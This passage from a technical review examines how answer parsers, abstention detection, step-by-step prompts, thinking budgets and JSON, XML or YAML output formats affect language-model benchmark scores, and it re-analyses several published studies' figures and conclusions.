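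Long and colleagues studied GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models are now of historical interest, but the study's best-known result still shows how the choice of measure affects a conclusion. Long and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on formatted examples cut the variance of its MMLU scores across seven ways of marking the answer from 235.33 to 0.71 (in squared percentage points). They define this variance using EstTrueE, which corrects for non-compliant replies, but their published scores give 235.33 only with SysE, which counts those replies as wrong. With EstTrueE, the starting variance is about 61, which makes the standard deviation 7.8 points instead of 15.3. By their own correction, about three quarters of the original variance came from counting non-compliant replies as wrong.

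### Does prompt sensitivity disappear with a better reader?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether models are as sensitive to prompt wording as earlier studies had found. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks. The multiple-choice templates varied the introduction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, such as "Answer: [choice]".

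The paper compared conventional automatic scoring with scoring by a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the reply and used to judge whether the two answers matched. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible because 12 scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025. Two older models showed the same pattern. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

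The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates produce the same ranking and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
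| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 for conventional scoring on NarrativeQA, but its table gives 0.59. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the middle column is the fair comparison because conventional scoring covered only the four open models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation among those four models is only 0.50 even with the judge. Adding three commercial models probably raises the correlation because they are clearly stronger, which makes most of the ranking easy to reproduce.

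Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is good for average accuracy under reworded prompts. Results on MATH also support this conclusion. The benchmark's conventional parser recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions and gives results as stable as the judge model's, so a careful parser can evidently produce stable results without a second model.

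The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about parsers, because conventional scoring there did not use written replies. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, a method called log-likelihood scoring, while the judge scored replies the model had written out. Switching methods changes both how the model answers and how its answers are scored, so the drop from 0.28 to 0.005 does not isolate the effect of better parsing.

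Their check by human annotators is also consistent with real sensitivity to the template. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. The judge mostly agreed with their majority verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), though less so on NarrativeQA (0.67). But only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under every template, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond. Twelve templates give many chances for a verdict to change, and some of the changes may be noise between runs. Even so, people confirmed these changes, which largely cancel out in the averages.

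The judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

The study also did not test the changes most likely to affect how a model works. Its templates don't compare step-by-step reasoning with a bare answer, or ordinary text with XML or JSON. If a model that must answer at once picks C, but would have reached B by writing out the steps, a lenient judge will read the C correctly and mark it wrong, because better reading can only recover the answer the model gave.

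### Abstentions that look like invalid replies

A parser that accepts only letters extracts nothing from "I'm not sure", so it may record an honest refusal as a format error.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to check their reasoning and abstain when unsure. The researchers sort every reply into one of three groups: a substantive answer, an explicit "I don't know" or an invalid output. Their parser looks only at the final answer, so doubts expressed in the reasoning do not count as abstention. Because a parser could be tuned to favor their method, they fix it in advance and compare four parsers as one of their robustness checks.

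The parser recognizes eight ways of abstaining, including "Unknown", "Cannot be determined" and "N/A". It detected between 96.5% and 100% of the replies that people had labeled as abstentions, depending on the wording. The trained model used the exact phrase "I don't know" in 229 of its 236 abstentions, so a parser that accepted only that phrase would have counted the other seven as invalid. It would have misclassified more abstentions from models that had only been prompted to abstain, because their wording varied more. Those models gave substantive answers to fewer questions than the trained model, so they probably abstained more often, and missing some of their abstentions would tend to understate that difference.

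The size of the error depends on how the scoring treats invalid replies. Variant B from the previous section had 120 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. If the parser failed to recognize ten of the abstentions and counted them as wrong, accuracy would stay at 60%, but the abstention rate would fall from 20% to 15% and attempted accuracy from 75% to 70.6% (120/170). Huang and colleagues leave invalid replies out of their version of attempted accuracy, so by their method it would stay at 75%, and only the abstention rate would be wrong.

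Some replies both answer and abstain, or give two different answers. Huang and colleagues found 53 contradictory replies among 3,220, including 11 with an abstention phrase inside a substantive answer and three with duplicated or nested tags. Overall accuracy was 71.5% when they treated 26 of these replies as invalid, 72.0% when they resolved the conflicts in the model's favor, and 71.3% when they dropped all 53. The share of questions with a substantive answer varied by 0.9 points across the three rules. Such conflicts hardly affect the scores of a model trained on this exact format, but this is weak evidence about models less used to it.

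*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tests whether models abstain when none of the options is right, and records incomplete and invalid replies separately from abstentions. It warns that changing the parser changes which replies are counted in the abstention rate, so rates from two parsers may be based on different sets of questions.

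## What happens to accuracy when the prompt stops asking for reasoning?

Removing the reasoning instruction can change the answer itself, not just how easily a parser can read it.

### Why written steps can change the answer

A model can build on the steps it has already written. In the train question, once it has written "9:40 to 10:40 is one hour", it only has to find the remaining 35 minutes. A model that answers directly draws the answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt. With reasoning, it first generates steps *r* and then draws the answer from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). Wrong steps also affect the answer, so a model that writes "10:40 to 11:15 is 45 minutes" will probably choose option C.

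The instruction to reason works through ordinary text prediction. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a request to explain the answer leads the model to begin with "Let's break down the problem step by step", and the steps follow from that opening.

Asking for a direct answer removes the model's space to work through a problem, unless the model has built-in thinking. Even with that thinking switched off, some reasoning may remain. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model (users can switch its thinking on or off), with thinking off. The model's visible replies to math problems still contained words typical of reflection, and a judge classed them as implicit reasoning. Replies from the older Qwen2.5-7B, which has no thinking mode, contained none.

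### Instructions, budgets and training

Three treatments often go under the name of "reasoning", and a result for one of them does not carry over to the others.

| Treatment | What changes | What a fair comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instruction | Words in the prompt | The model and its thinking settings |
| Larger thinking budget | How much the model may think before replying | The model and the prompt |
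| Training to reason | The model's weights | The prompt and the length limits |

The controls for built-in thinking differ between models. *HRBench* (2026) lists effort levels for gpt-oss-20B, a numeric token limit for Seed-OSS-36B and an on/off switch for Kimi-K2.5. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort setting from "none" to "max", and OpenAI bills the thinking tokens as output.

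*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that combining step-by-step prompting with reasoning models lowered performance on tasks from cognitive psychology. But the largest loss in that research, 36.3 points, is the gap between OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, two differently trained models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. The guide also recommends telling models to "think hard" and giving them a larger thinking budget. Following that advice changes the prompt and the budget at once, which makes their effects easy to confuse.

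### Seven open models told to reason but answer with one letter

In their "chain-of-thought" prompts for multiple-choice questions, Manik and Wang told models to give only the answer, with no explanation. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 ARC-Challenge questions under three prompts with this rule.

| Model | Plain prompt | With "Let's think step by step" | With that phrase and three worked examples |
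|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 92.2% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.6% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 76.2% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% | 31.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4% | 37.2% | 45.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.4% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 24.8% | 24.8% | 27.0% |

The phrase alone never raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.2 points. These results are weak evidence about the value of reasoning, since the rules prohibited reasoning.

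The low Qwen and Phi scores probably don't measure direct answering either. Phi-4-Reasoning wrote thinking traces in nearly all its replies, despite the rule. With the step-by-step prompt, it took about 5 seconds per question on ARC-Challenge, 10 on the grade-school math set GSM8K and 19 on the harder MATH set, with length limits of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens respectively. The time roughly doubled whenever the limit doubled, so the model was probably cut off on almost every question.

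The parser then seems to have picked up stray letters. In the original files for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct option was A for every selected question, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.4% with the step-by-step prompt. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and revised the parser, the model's score fell to 5.4%, and the parser failed to extract an answer from 94.2% of its replies. If the ARC-Challenge parser was also picking up a stray "A" from unfinished text, it would have marked the model correct about a quarter of the time, which is close to the model's score there.

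Contradictory instructions also affected models that could follow the format. On the shuffled TruthfulQA questions, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 60.4% to 42.2% and raised its share of unparsed replies from 16.2% to 47.6%. Among the replies that the parser could read, accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, although the two figures cover different sets of questions.

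On GSM8K and MATH, every prompt, including the one labeled "zero-shot", already allowed up to four short reasoning steps. The comparison therefore tests only whether the familiar phrase adds anything to an existing request for reasoning. On 500 GSM8K questions, adding the phrase changed no model's accuracy by more than 3 points.

### What changed when the rules allowed reasoning

In a 500-question ablation (a test that changes one part of a setup), Manik and Wang replaced the answer-only instruction with one asking for up to four short steps and a marked final line. They ran it on four of the models: the two larger Gemmas, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning. The table shows averages over these four.

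| Prompt | Strict parser | Alternative parser | Unparsed by strict parser | Replies with the marked final line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step phrase, answer only | 57.9% | 72.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Step-by-step phrase, reasoning allowed | 89.3% | 92.0% | 7.4% | 92.7% |
| Worked examples, answer only | 63.8% | 69.6% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| Worked examples, reasoning allowed | 82.3% | 85.8% | 9.9% | 90.2% |

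Without worked examples, strict accuracy rose by 31.4 points. When the alternative parser scored the same replies, accuracy rose by 19.1 points, so roughly 12 points of the strict gain came from answers that were easier to parse. With worked examples, accuracy rose by 18.5 points under strict scoring and 16.2 under the alternative parser, so easier parsing accounted for only about 2 points.

Most of the improvement must have come from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the two models with the doubtful baselines. The two Gemmas already averaged 86.8% under the answer-only rule with the phrase, so they could have gained at most 13 points on average. For the overall average to reach 89.3%, the other two models must have risen from an average of 29% to at least 78%.

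Much of Phi-4-Reasoning's gain probably did not come from better reasoning. On a 238-question subset, a lenient reading of its answer-only replies raised its accuracy from 29.4% to 81.9%. It had often worked out the right option but did not present it in the required format. Even the 19-point gain probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because no parser can recover an answer that the model had no room to write. The Gemma models offer a cleaner test. They already averaged 91.4% with the plain answer-only prompt, which leaves less than 9 points for reasoning to add.

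### A reliability audit with five prompts

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. Their main results on reasoning come from five instruction-tuned models on ARC-Challenge. They used five prompt variants:

- a baseline that asks for only the letter of the correct option
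- the instruction and list of labels placed before the question
- three solved examples before the question
- no instruction, only "The answer is:" after the question
- a request to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

The first four prompts call for direct answers, and the models had 32 tokens for each reply. For the fifth, they had 256. Karmakar and Chatterjee first scored every reply with a rule that looks for the answer in the first character. They then scored the step-by-step replies in two other ways. One searches the text for phrases such as "Final answer: B". The other adds "Final answer:" to the end of the reply and uses constrained decoding to make the model produce one letter from A to D.

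| Model | Direct prompts (mean of four) | Step by step, first character | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Mean | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

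With the original scoring, accuracy seemed to drop 65 points when the prompt asked for reasoning, and all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt asked for the letter on the last line, but the scoring rule checked the start of the reply. Its fallback found only letters alone on a line, so it missed "The correct answer is B". On MMLU-Pro, whose options run from A to J, the same rule would count a reply that opens with "First" as option F.

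Once the scoring matches the prompt, reasoning makes little difference on this benchmark. The forced-letter average is about one point above the direct average, well within chance variation for 500 questions. Only Gemma 3 4B has a sizable gain, 8 points, but its baseline includes at least one poor prompt. Its accuracy varied by 37 points across the four direct prompts. Their mean was 70.5%, so the best one must have scored nearly 80%, slightly more than the model scored with reasoning.

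Qwen2.5 7B sometimes repeated "B. B. B." until it reached the 256-token limit, and the phrase search then picked an early repetition. The forced letter avoids this problem, but the model generates it after the original response, so it can turn an unfinished argument into an answer. It therefore measures what the model could have answered after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. A longer limit might show a larger benefit from reasoning.

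The 32-token limit may distort the direct results for a model trained to reason. Scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Karmakar and Chatterjee included in a supplementary group, varied across the four direct prompts by 56.8 points on ARC-Challenge and by 91.6 points on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive. Such a model can easily use 32 tokens before it gives an answer, so these differences may reflect where the limit cut off its replies more than how it responds to wording.

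On the same benchmark, allowing models to reason appeared to raise accuracy by 31 points in one study and lower it by 65 in the other. After corrections for how the answers were read, the gain is at most about 19 points in the first study and about one point in the second.

### "Think step by step" for models that already think

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" with seven open reasoning models on six math benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 28 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in seven. The table shows four of the models, with accuracy in percent without and with the phrase.

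| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 5.7 → 32.8 | 14.4 → 37.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 30.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 78.2 → 79.4 | 64.3 → 68.4 | 36.7 → 3.3 | 62.5 → 52.5 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 82.7 → 92.0 | 42.3 → 75.6 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 20.0 → 55.0 |
| OpenO1 8B | 74.9 → 74.9 | 36.1 → 36.1 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 32.5 → 22.5 |

The baseline casts doubt on Ge and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step prompting remains vital for mathematical reasoning in such models. Without the step-by-step phrase, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 22 points below the 8-billion-parameter one on MATH and 27 points below it on AIME, a competition with very hard problems. The larger model's prompt used a bare "Question:" and "Answer:", while the smaller, Llama-based model's prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:". Many replies to the direct prompt contained fewer than 30 thinking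 tokens, so the bare template often seems to have failed to start the models' usual thinking. A single worked example raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 56.7% on AIME, which also suggests that the direct prompt had left most of its ability unused.

The phrase also came after "Answer:", so the models continued from it as if they had written it themselves. Small cues in that position can have large effects. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an opening "Okay" triggers reasoning in hybrid models, while a particular pattern of line breaks after the marker for the thinking phase suppresses it. These cues had a larger effect than the instruction to think or not to think.

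In Ge and colleagues' tests, the phrase often made replies less repetitive. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of reflections, such as "Wait", fell from 414 per problem to about 8. Hundreds of reflections on one problem suggest the model was repeating itself. On the easier benchmarks, a limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off such replies, so some of the gain there could come from more replies finishing within the limit.

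In a smaller test of clinical reasoning, step-by-step prompts did not improve the scores of models with built-in thinking. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 40 questions. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy went from 22.8% to 22.3% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 28.5% for Gemini 2.5. Among models without built-in thinking, GPT-4o mini rose from 10.5% to 18.3%, but GPT-4o stayed at 15.0%. Forty questions are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

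*Omanic* (2026) found larger gains from asking for reasoning with newer models, on questions that require four linked steps. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 94.8% on the first step and from 51.7% to 78.7% on the fourth. GPT-4o, which has no built-in thinking, improved by a similar amount on the fourth step. GPT-5.1 therefore probably did little or no thinking before its direct replies, and the instruction gave it room to reason that it otherwise lacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores rose on multiple-choice questions but fell on open-ended ones, where the metrics compare the answer's wording with a reference.

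Replies were much longer with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. The average output was 35 times as long for GPT-5.4 and about 176 times as long for Gemini 3 Flash. It was only 4.4 times as long for Claude Opus 4.5, mainly because that model's "direct" replies were already long.

### What a larger thinking budget adds

Thinking-budget experiments keep the prompt fixed and vary how many tokens the model may use for thinking. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on finding the timestamp of a passage in a transcript. Allowing some thinking raised accuracy by up to 36% with badly structured prompts. Larger budgets didn't noticeably raise it further, because the model typically used only 600 to 850 thinking tokens whatever the limit.

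*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) limited DeepSeek-R1 to between 64 and 1,024 thinking tokens on GSM8K and had it answer from its unfinished thoughts when it hit the limit. Without a tight limit, it used 1,388 tokens on average. Cutting its output nearly in half did not substantially reduce its accuracy.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) skipped the thinking phase. As the number of attempts per problem increased, the models became at least as likely to solve the problem in one of them as they were with thinking, and they used far fewer tokens. This doesn't improve scores on a benchmark that grades a single answer, because the evaluator has no way to pick out the correct attempt.

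### Which tasks benefit

The broadest evidence on which tasks benefit from reasoning comes from older models without built-in thinking. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting gave strong gains mainly on math and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. This fits the workspace explanation, because calculations have intermediate results worth writing down and questions about a single fact often don't. The four-step questions in *Omanic* show that the benefit can extend beyond math when one answer depends on another.

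Written reasoning helps less when the model has already selected an answer or does not apply the right criteria. In the clinical study, many of the written explanations repeated figures or a clinician's statements from the question without applying the required formal criteria, and seemed to justify an answer the model had already selected.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources, switching built-in thinking on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones, and thinking did not make any model better at telling them apart.

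## Do XML tags and JSON lower accuracy?

Even when a prompt asks for reasoning, requiring it in JSON or XML can change a model's score. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether such formats make models less accurate. Many of the largest drops in accuracy they reported came from replies that gave the answer before the reasoning, or that a program could not read. Smaller drops remained after researchers fixed both problems.

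### The study that started the dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five main models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of its tasks need reasoning: GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. In Shuffled Objects, people swap items and the model must work out who ends up with what. Four others are classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

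They compared freeform replies with three levels of restriction, from strictest to loosest:

- JSON mode, a setting in the provider's programming interface that makes the model produce JSON
- a prompt that asks for JSON, XML or YAML (a format based on indented lines), with one field for reasoning and one for the answer
- a freeform reply that the model then converts to the required format.

Each task had nine prompts, which combined three task descriptions with three wordings of the format instruction. Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers. Converting a finished reply to the required format barely changed the scores, since the model had already answered.

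The table shows average GSM8K accuracy in percent. In each format column, the first number comes from prompts that only named the format and the second from prompts that also gave a schema.

| Model | Freeform | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 → 89.2 | 89.3 → 88.2 | 89.2 → 87.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 → 23.4 | 87.0 → 79.8 | 82.9 → 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 → 49.3 | 60.5 → 45.1 | 71.6 → 73.9 |
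| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 → 48.9 | 65.1 → 56.7 | 69.4 → 46.1 |

The accuracy lost to formatting varied widely between models. When the prompt only named the format, Gemini lost almost nothing and Claude lost at most 3.6 points, but Llama lost 6 to 10 points in every format. Adding a schema increased most of these losses. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Claude's JSON scores with a schema had a standard deviation of 22.9 points across the nine prompts, so the average of 23.4% describes few of them well.

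No format was consistently the worst. With a schema, accuracy fell below the freeform score in 10 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning task for JSON, 12 for YAML and 13 for XML. But JSON raised some scores, including Gemini's on Last Letter (from 65.4% to 77.0%) and Claude's on Shuffled Objects (from 36.6% to 49.3%).

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

JSON mode produced the largest drops in accuracy. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in freeform and 1.8% in JSON mode. Gemini fell from 65.4% to 0.7%, and Llama from 70.1% to 7.6%.

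When Tam and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies, they found that every one put the answer field before the reasoning field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that JSON mode makes valid JSON more likely but doesn't guarantee any particular schema, so nothing in the setting stopped the model from answering first. For the train question, compare these two replies:

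- `{"reasoning": "9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes.", "answer": "B"}`
- `{"answer": "B", "reasoning": "9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes."}`

Both are valid JSON with identical contents, but the second is direct answering with an explanation added afterward.

Two later tests changed only the order of the fields. In *Structured outputs* (2024), Dylan Castillo gave GPT-4o reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. The program rejected any reply with the fields in the wrong order and tried again. Over three runs, accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first, a statistically significant difference. In *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, Dhaval Singh adapted Castillo's code to the three reasoning tasks from the original dispute and found much larger differences.

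| Model and task | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | 94.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, Last Letter | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, Shuffled Objects | 79.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 95.8% | 53.8% |

JSON can't have caused these gaps of 42 to 87 points, because both versions used it. The gaps show how much these tasks depend on writing out the steps before answering. The answer-first score on Last Letter is close to the 1.8% that GPT-3.5 Turbo got in JSON mode, so field order alone could explain most of that drop. Field order should matter much less for models with built-in thinking, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lack.

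Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer Structured Outputs setting, which guarantees that a reply matches the schema. JSON mode lowered scores by 7.6 points on GSM8K, 6.4 on Shuffled Objects and 7.1 on Last Letter. Structured Outputs lowered them by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Shuffled Objects, and raised them by 3.0 on Last Letter. These differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, but they don't fit the paper's general finding that stricter restrictions lower scores more.

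### Were parsing errors to blame?

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. In their best example, Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, only 0.15% of JSON replies failed to parse, yet accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 70.1% for freeform replies.

Results on GSM8K are mixed. The table shows the six largest losses in accuracy with a schema. The last column divides accuracy by the share of replies that the program could read, the same correction Long and colleagues used. This correction is valid only if unreadable replies scored zero.

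| Model and format | Freeform accuracy | Accuracy with schema | Parsing errors | Accuracy of readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, JSON | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, XML | 76.0% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, YAML | 75.1% | 46.1% | 33.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, JSON | 76.0% | 49.3% | 0.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, JSON | 75.1% | 48.9% | 22.8% | 63.3% |
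| Llama 3 8B, XML | 75.1% | 56.7% | 7.6% | 61.4% |

Claude's 23.4% mostly reflects parsing errors. The parser could not read 60.1% of its replies, so its score could have been at most 39.9%. If the unreadable replies were correct as often as its freeform replies, its true accuracy was about 75%, and the drop in accuracy from the format shrinks from 63 points to 11. Parsing errors also explain most of Llama's loss in YAML.

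Parsing errors explain almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses. But a low error rate shows only that a program could read the replies. A reply that gives the answer before the reasoning can still be parsed, so the error rate would not reveal the problem that sharply lowered the JSON-mode scores.

Two further results suggest that invalid syntax lowered the weaker models' scores. Scores in JSON and YAML rose when Claude 3 Haiku repaired the unreadable replies from itself and Llama. On GSM8K, Llama scored 65.4% in JSON mode but 48.9% when the prompt merely asked for JSON with a schema. JSON mode is stricter, and it probably helped by preventing invalid replies.

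### Classification often improved

On the four classification tasks, asking for JSON raised accuracy in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose most on the diagnosis task, where all five models improved by 11 to 30 points. Gemini scored 41.6% on that task in freeform, 60.3% with a JSON instruction, and 84.9% in JSON mode. On the stereotype-labeling task, JSON lowered the scores of four of the five models, Llama's by 26 points.

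Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by limiting the possible answers, while freeform replies introduce distractions and parsing errors. A schema that lists the 49 diseases as allowed values would limit the answers, but a plain request for JSON, which doesn't limit them, also improved every model's diagnoses.

Some of the gain may come from poor freeform prompts. Claude's freeform scores on this task had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across prompts, compared with 1.1 for JSON. One of the three published task descriptions contains an instruction to extract the final answer from a response, which seems meant for the parser. If the models received that text, some may not have recognized that the task was to diagnose a patient.

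### Kurt's reply

Kurt responded in November 2024 on behalf of .txt, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. Kurt re-scored the stored replies and also objected that the prompts for freeform and structured replies did not match.

The mismatch between the JSON-mode and freeform prompts could be large. For Last Letter, one recorded JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. The freeform prompt specified the form of the reply, including the phrase that should introduce the answer.

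Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with a new JSON prompt for Last Letter. The prompt named both fields, put the reasoning first and included a worked example with four names, like the real questions, instead of the original two. Constrained decoding limited the reasoning to 250 characters and the answer to four capital letters. The table gives the results for all three tasks.

| Task | Structured | Unstructured |
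|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Last Letter | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.44 | 0.41 |

These scores are good evidence that a sensible JSON prompt need not cause the collapse reported in the original paper, but weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that structured generation improves performance. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the gain is about six questions. In an exact McNemar test, a net gain of six is significant only if structured generation missed no question that unstructured generation got right.

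The Last Letter comparison also used the same JSON prompt for both scores. The "unstructured" score of 0.73 came from running that prompt without constrained decoding. The comparison therefore shows the effect of having software enforce a format that the model has already been asked to use, not the effect of asking for JSON instead of ordinary text. In a separate run with the text prompt, the model scored 0.66 under a flexible parser, but that prompt differed in other ways too, so the seven-point advantage for JSON may come from better instructions.

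### Castillo's rerun

In a first round of tests with GPT-4o mini, structured output lowered performance on some tasks. Castillo (2024) then repeated the three reasoning tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*.

At first, Gemini lost more than ten points on every task when the service enforced a schema. Google's Python library caused these losses by sorting the fields alphabetically before the model generated its reply. This put "answer" before "reasoning", so the model always had to answer first. Castillo confirmed the sorting with 100 random schemas, then removed the large losses by renaming the answer field "solution", which put it after "reasoning". A newer version of Google's library seems to have fixed the problem.

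The table shows accuracy in percent after that change. In the "JSON requested" column, the prompt contained the schema, and the service was set to return JSON. In the last column, the service itself enforced the schema.

| Task and prompt | Freeform | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K, three examples | 94.8 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| Last Letter, no examples | 82.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
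| Last Letter, three examples | 80.0 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| Shuffled Objects, no examples | 97.2 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Shuffled Objects, three examples | 92.7 | 98.4 | 85.0 |

Freeform replies and requested JSON each scored higher in three of the six comparisons, which contradicts the broad claim that JSON harms reasoning. Enforced JSON scored lower than freeform in five of the six, which contradicts Kurt's claim that structure helps in every case.

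Most of the gaps are small, but the 11-point loss on Shuffled Objects without examples is too large to be chance. The percentages match a set of 246 questions, with 239 right in freeform and 212 under the enforced schema. Freeform got only seven questions wrong, so the schema could have corrected at most seven. Even then, 34 answers would have gone from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, for which McNemar's test gives a *p* of about 0.00003. This result covers only one model, one task and one pair of prompts.

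Better prompts mattered more than any of these format differences. Gemini's freeform score on Shuffled Objects was 58.2% in the original study and 97.2% in Castillo's, a difference of 39 points.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which are trained only to continue text. It frequently hurt models trained to follow instructions on tasks that require generating text. *The Format Tax* (2026) traces most of the loss to the request for a format rather than its enforcement, but Castillo saw the opposite with Gemini.

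### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express tested whether structured formats lower GPT-4o's accuracy. They gave the model eight sets of questions and used paired tests to compare freeform replies with JSON, XML and YAML on each set. The matched prompts all asked for the reasoning first and then the answer.

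They also varied the role that the prompt assigned to the model. One version used a role that suited the task, such as a math teacher, and the other four told the model to act as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. The analysis of each pairing of a question set and a format had three steps:

1. For each role, McNemar's test compared the freeform and formatted answers to the same questions. The researchers combined the five *p*-values into one, with an adjustment for the overlap between tests on the same questions.
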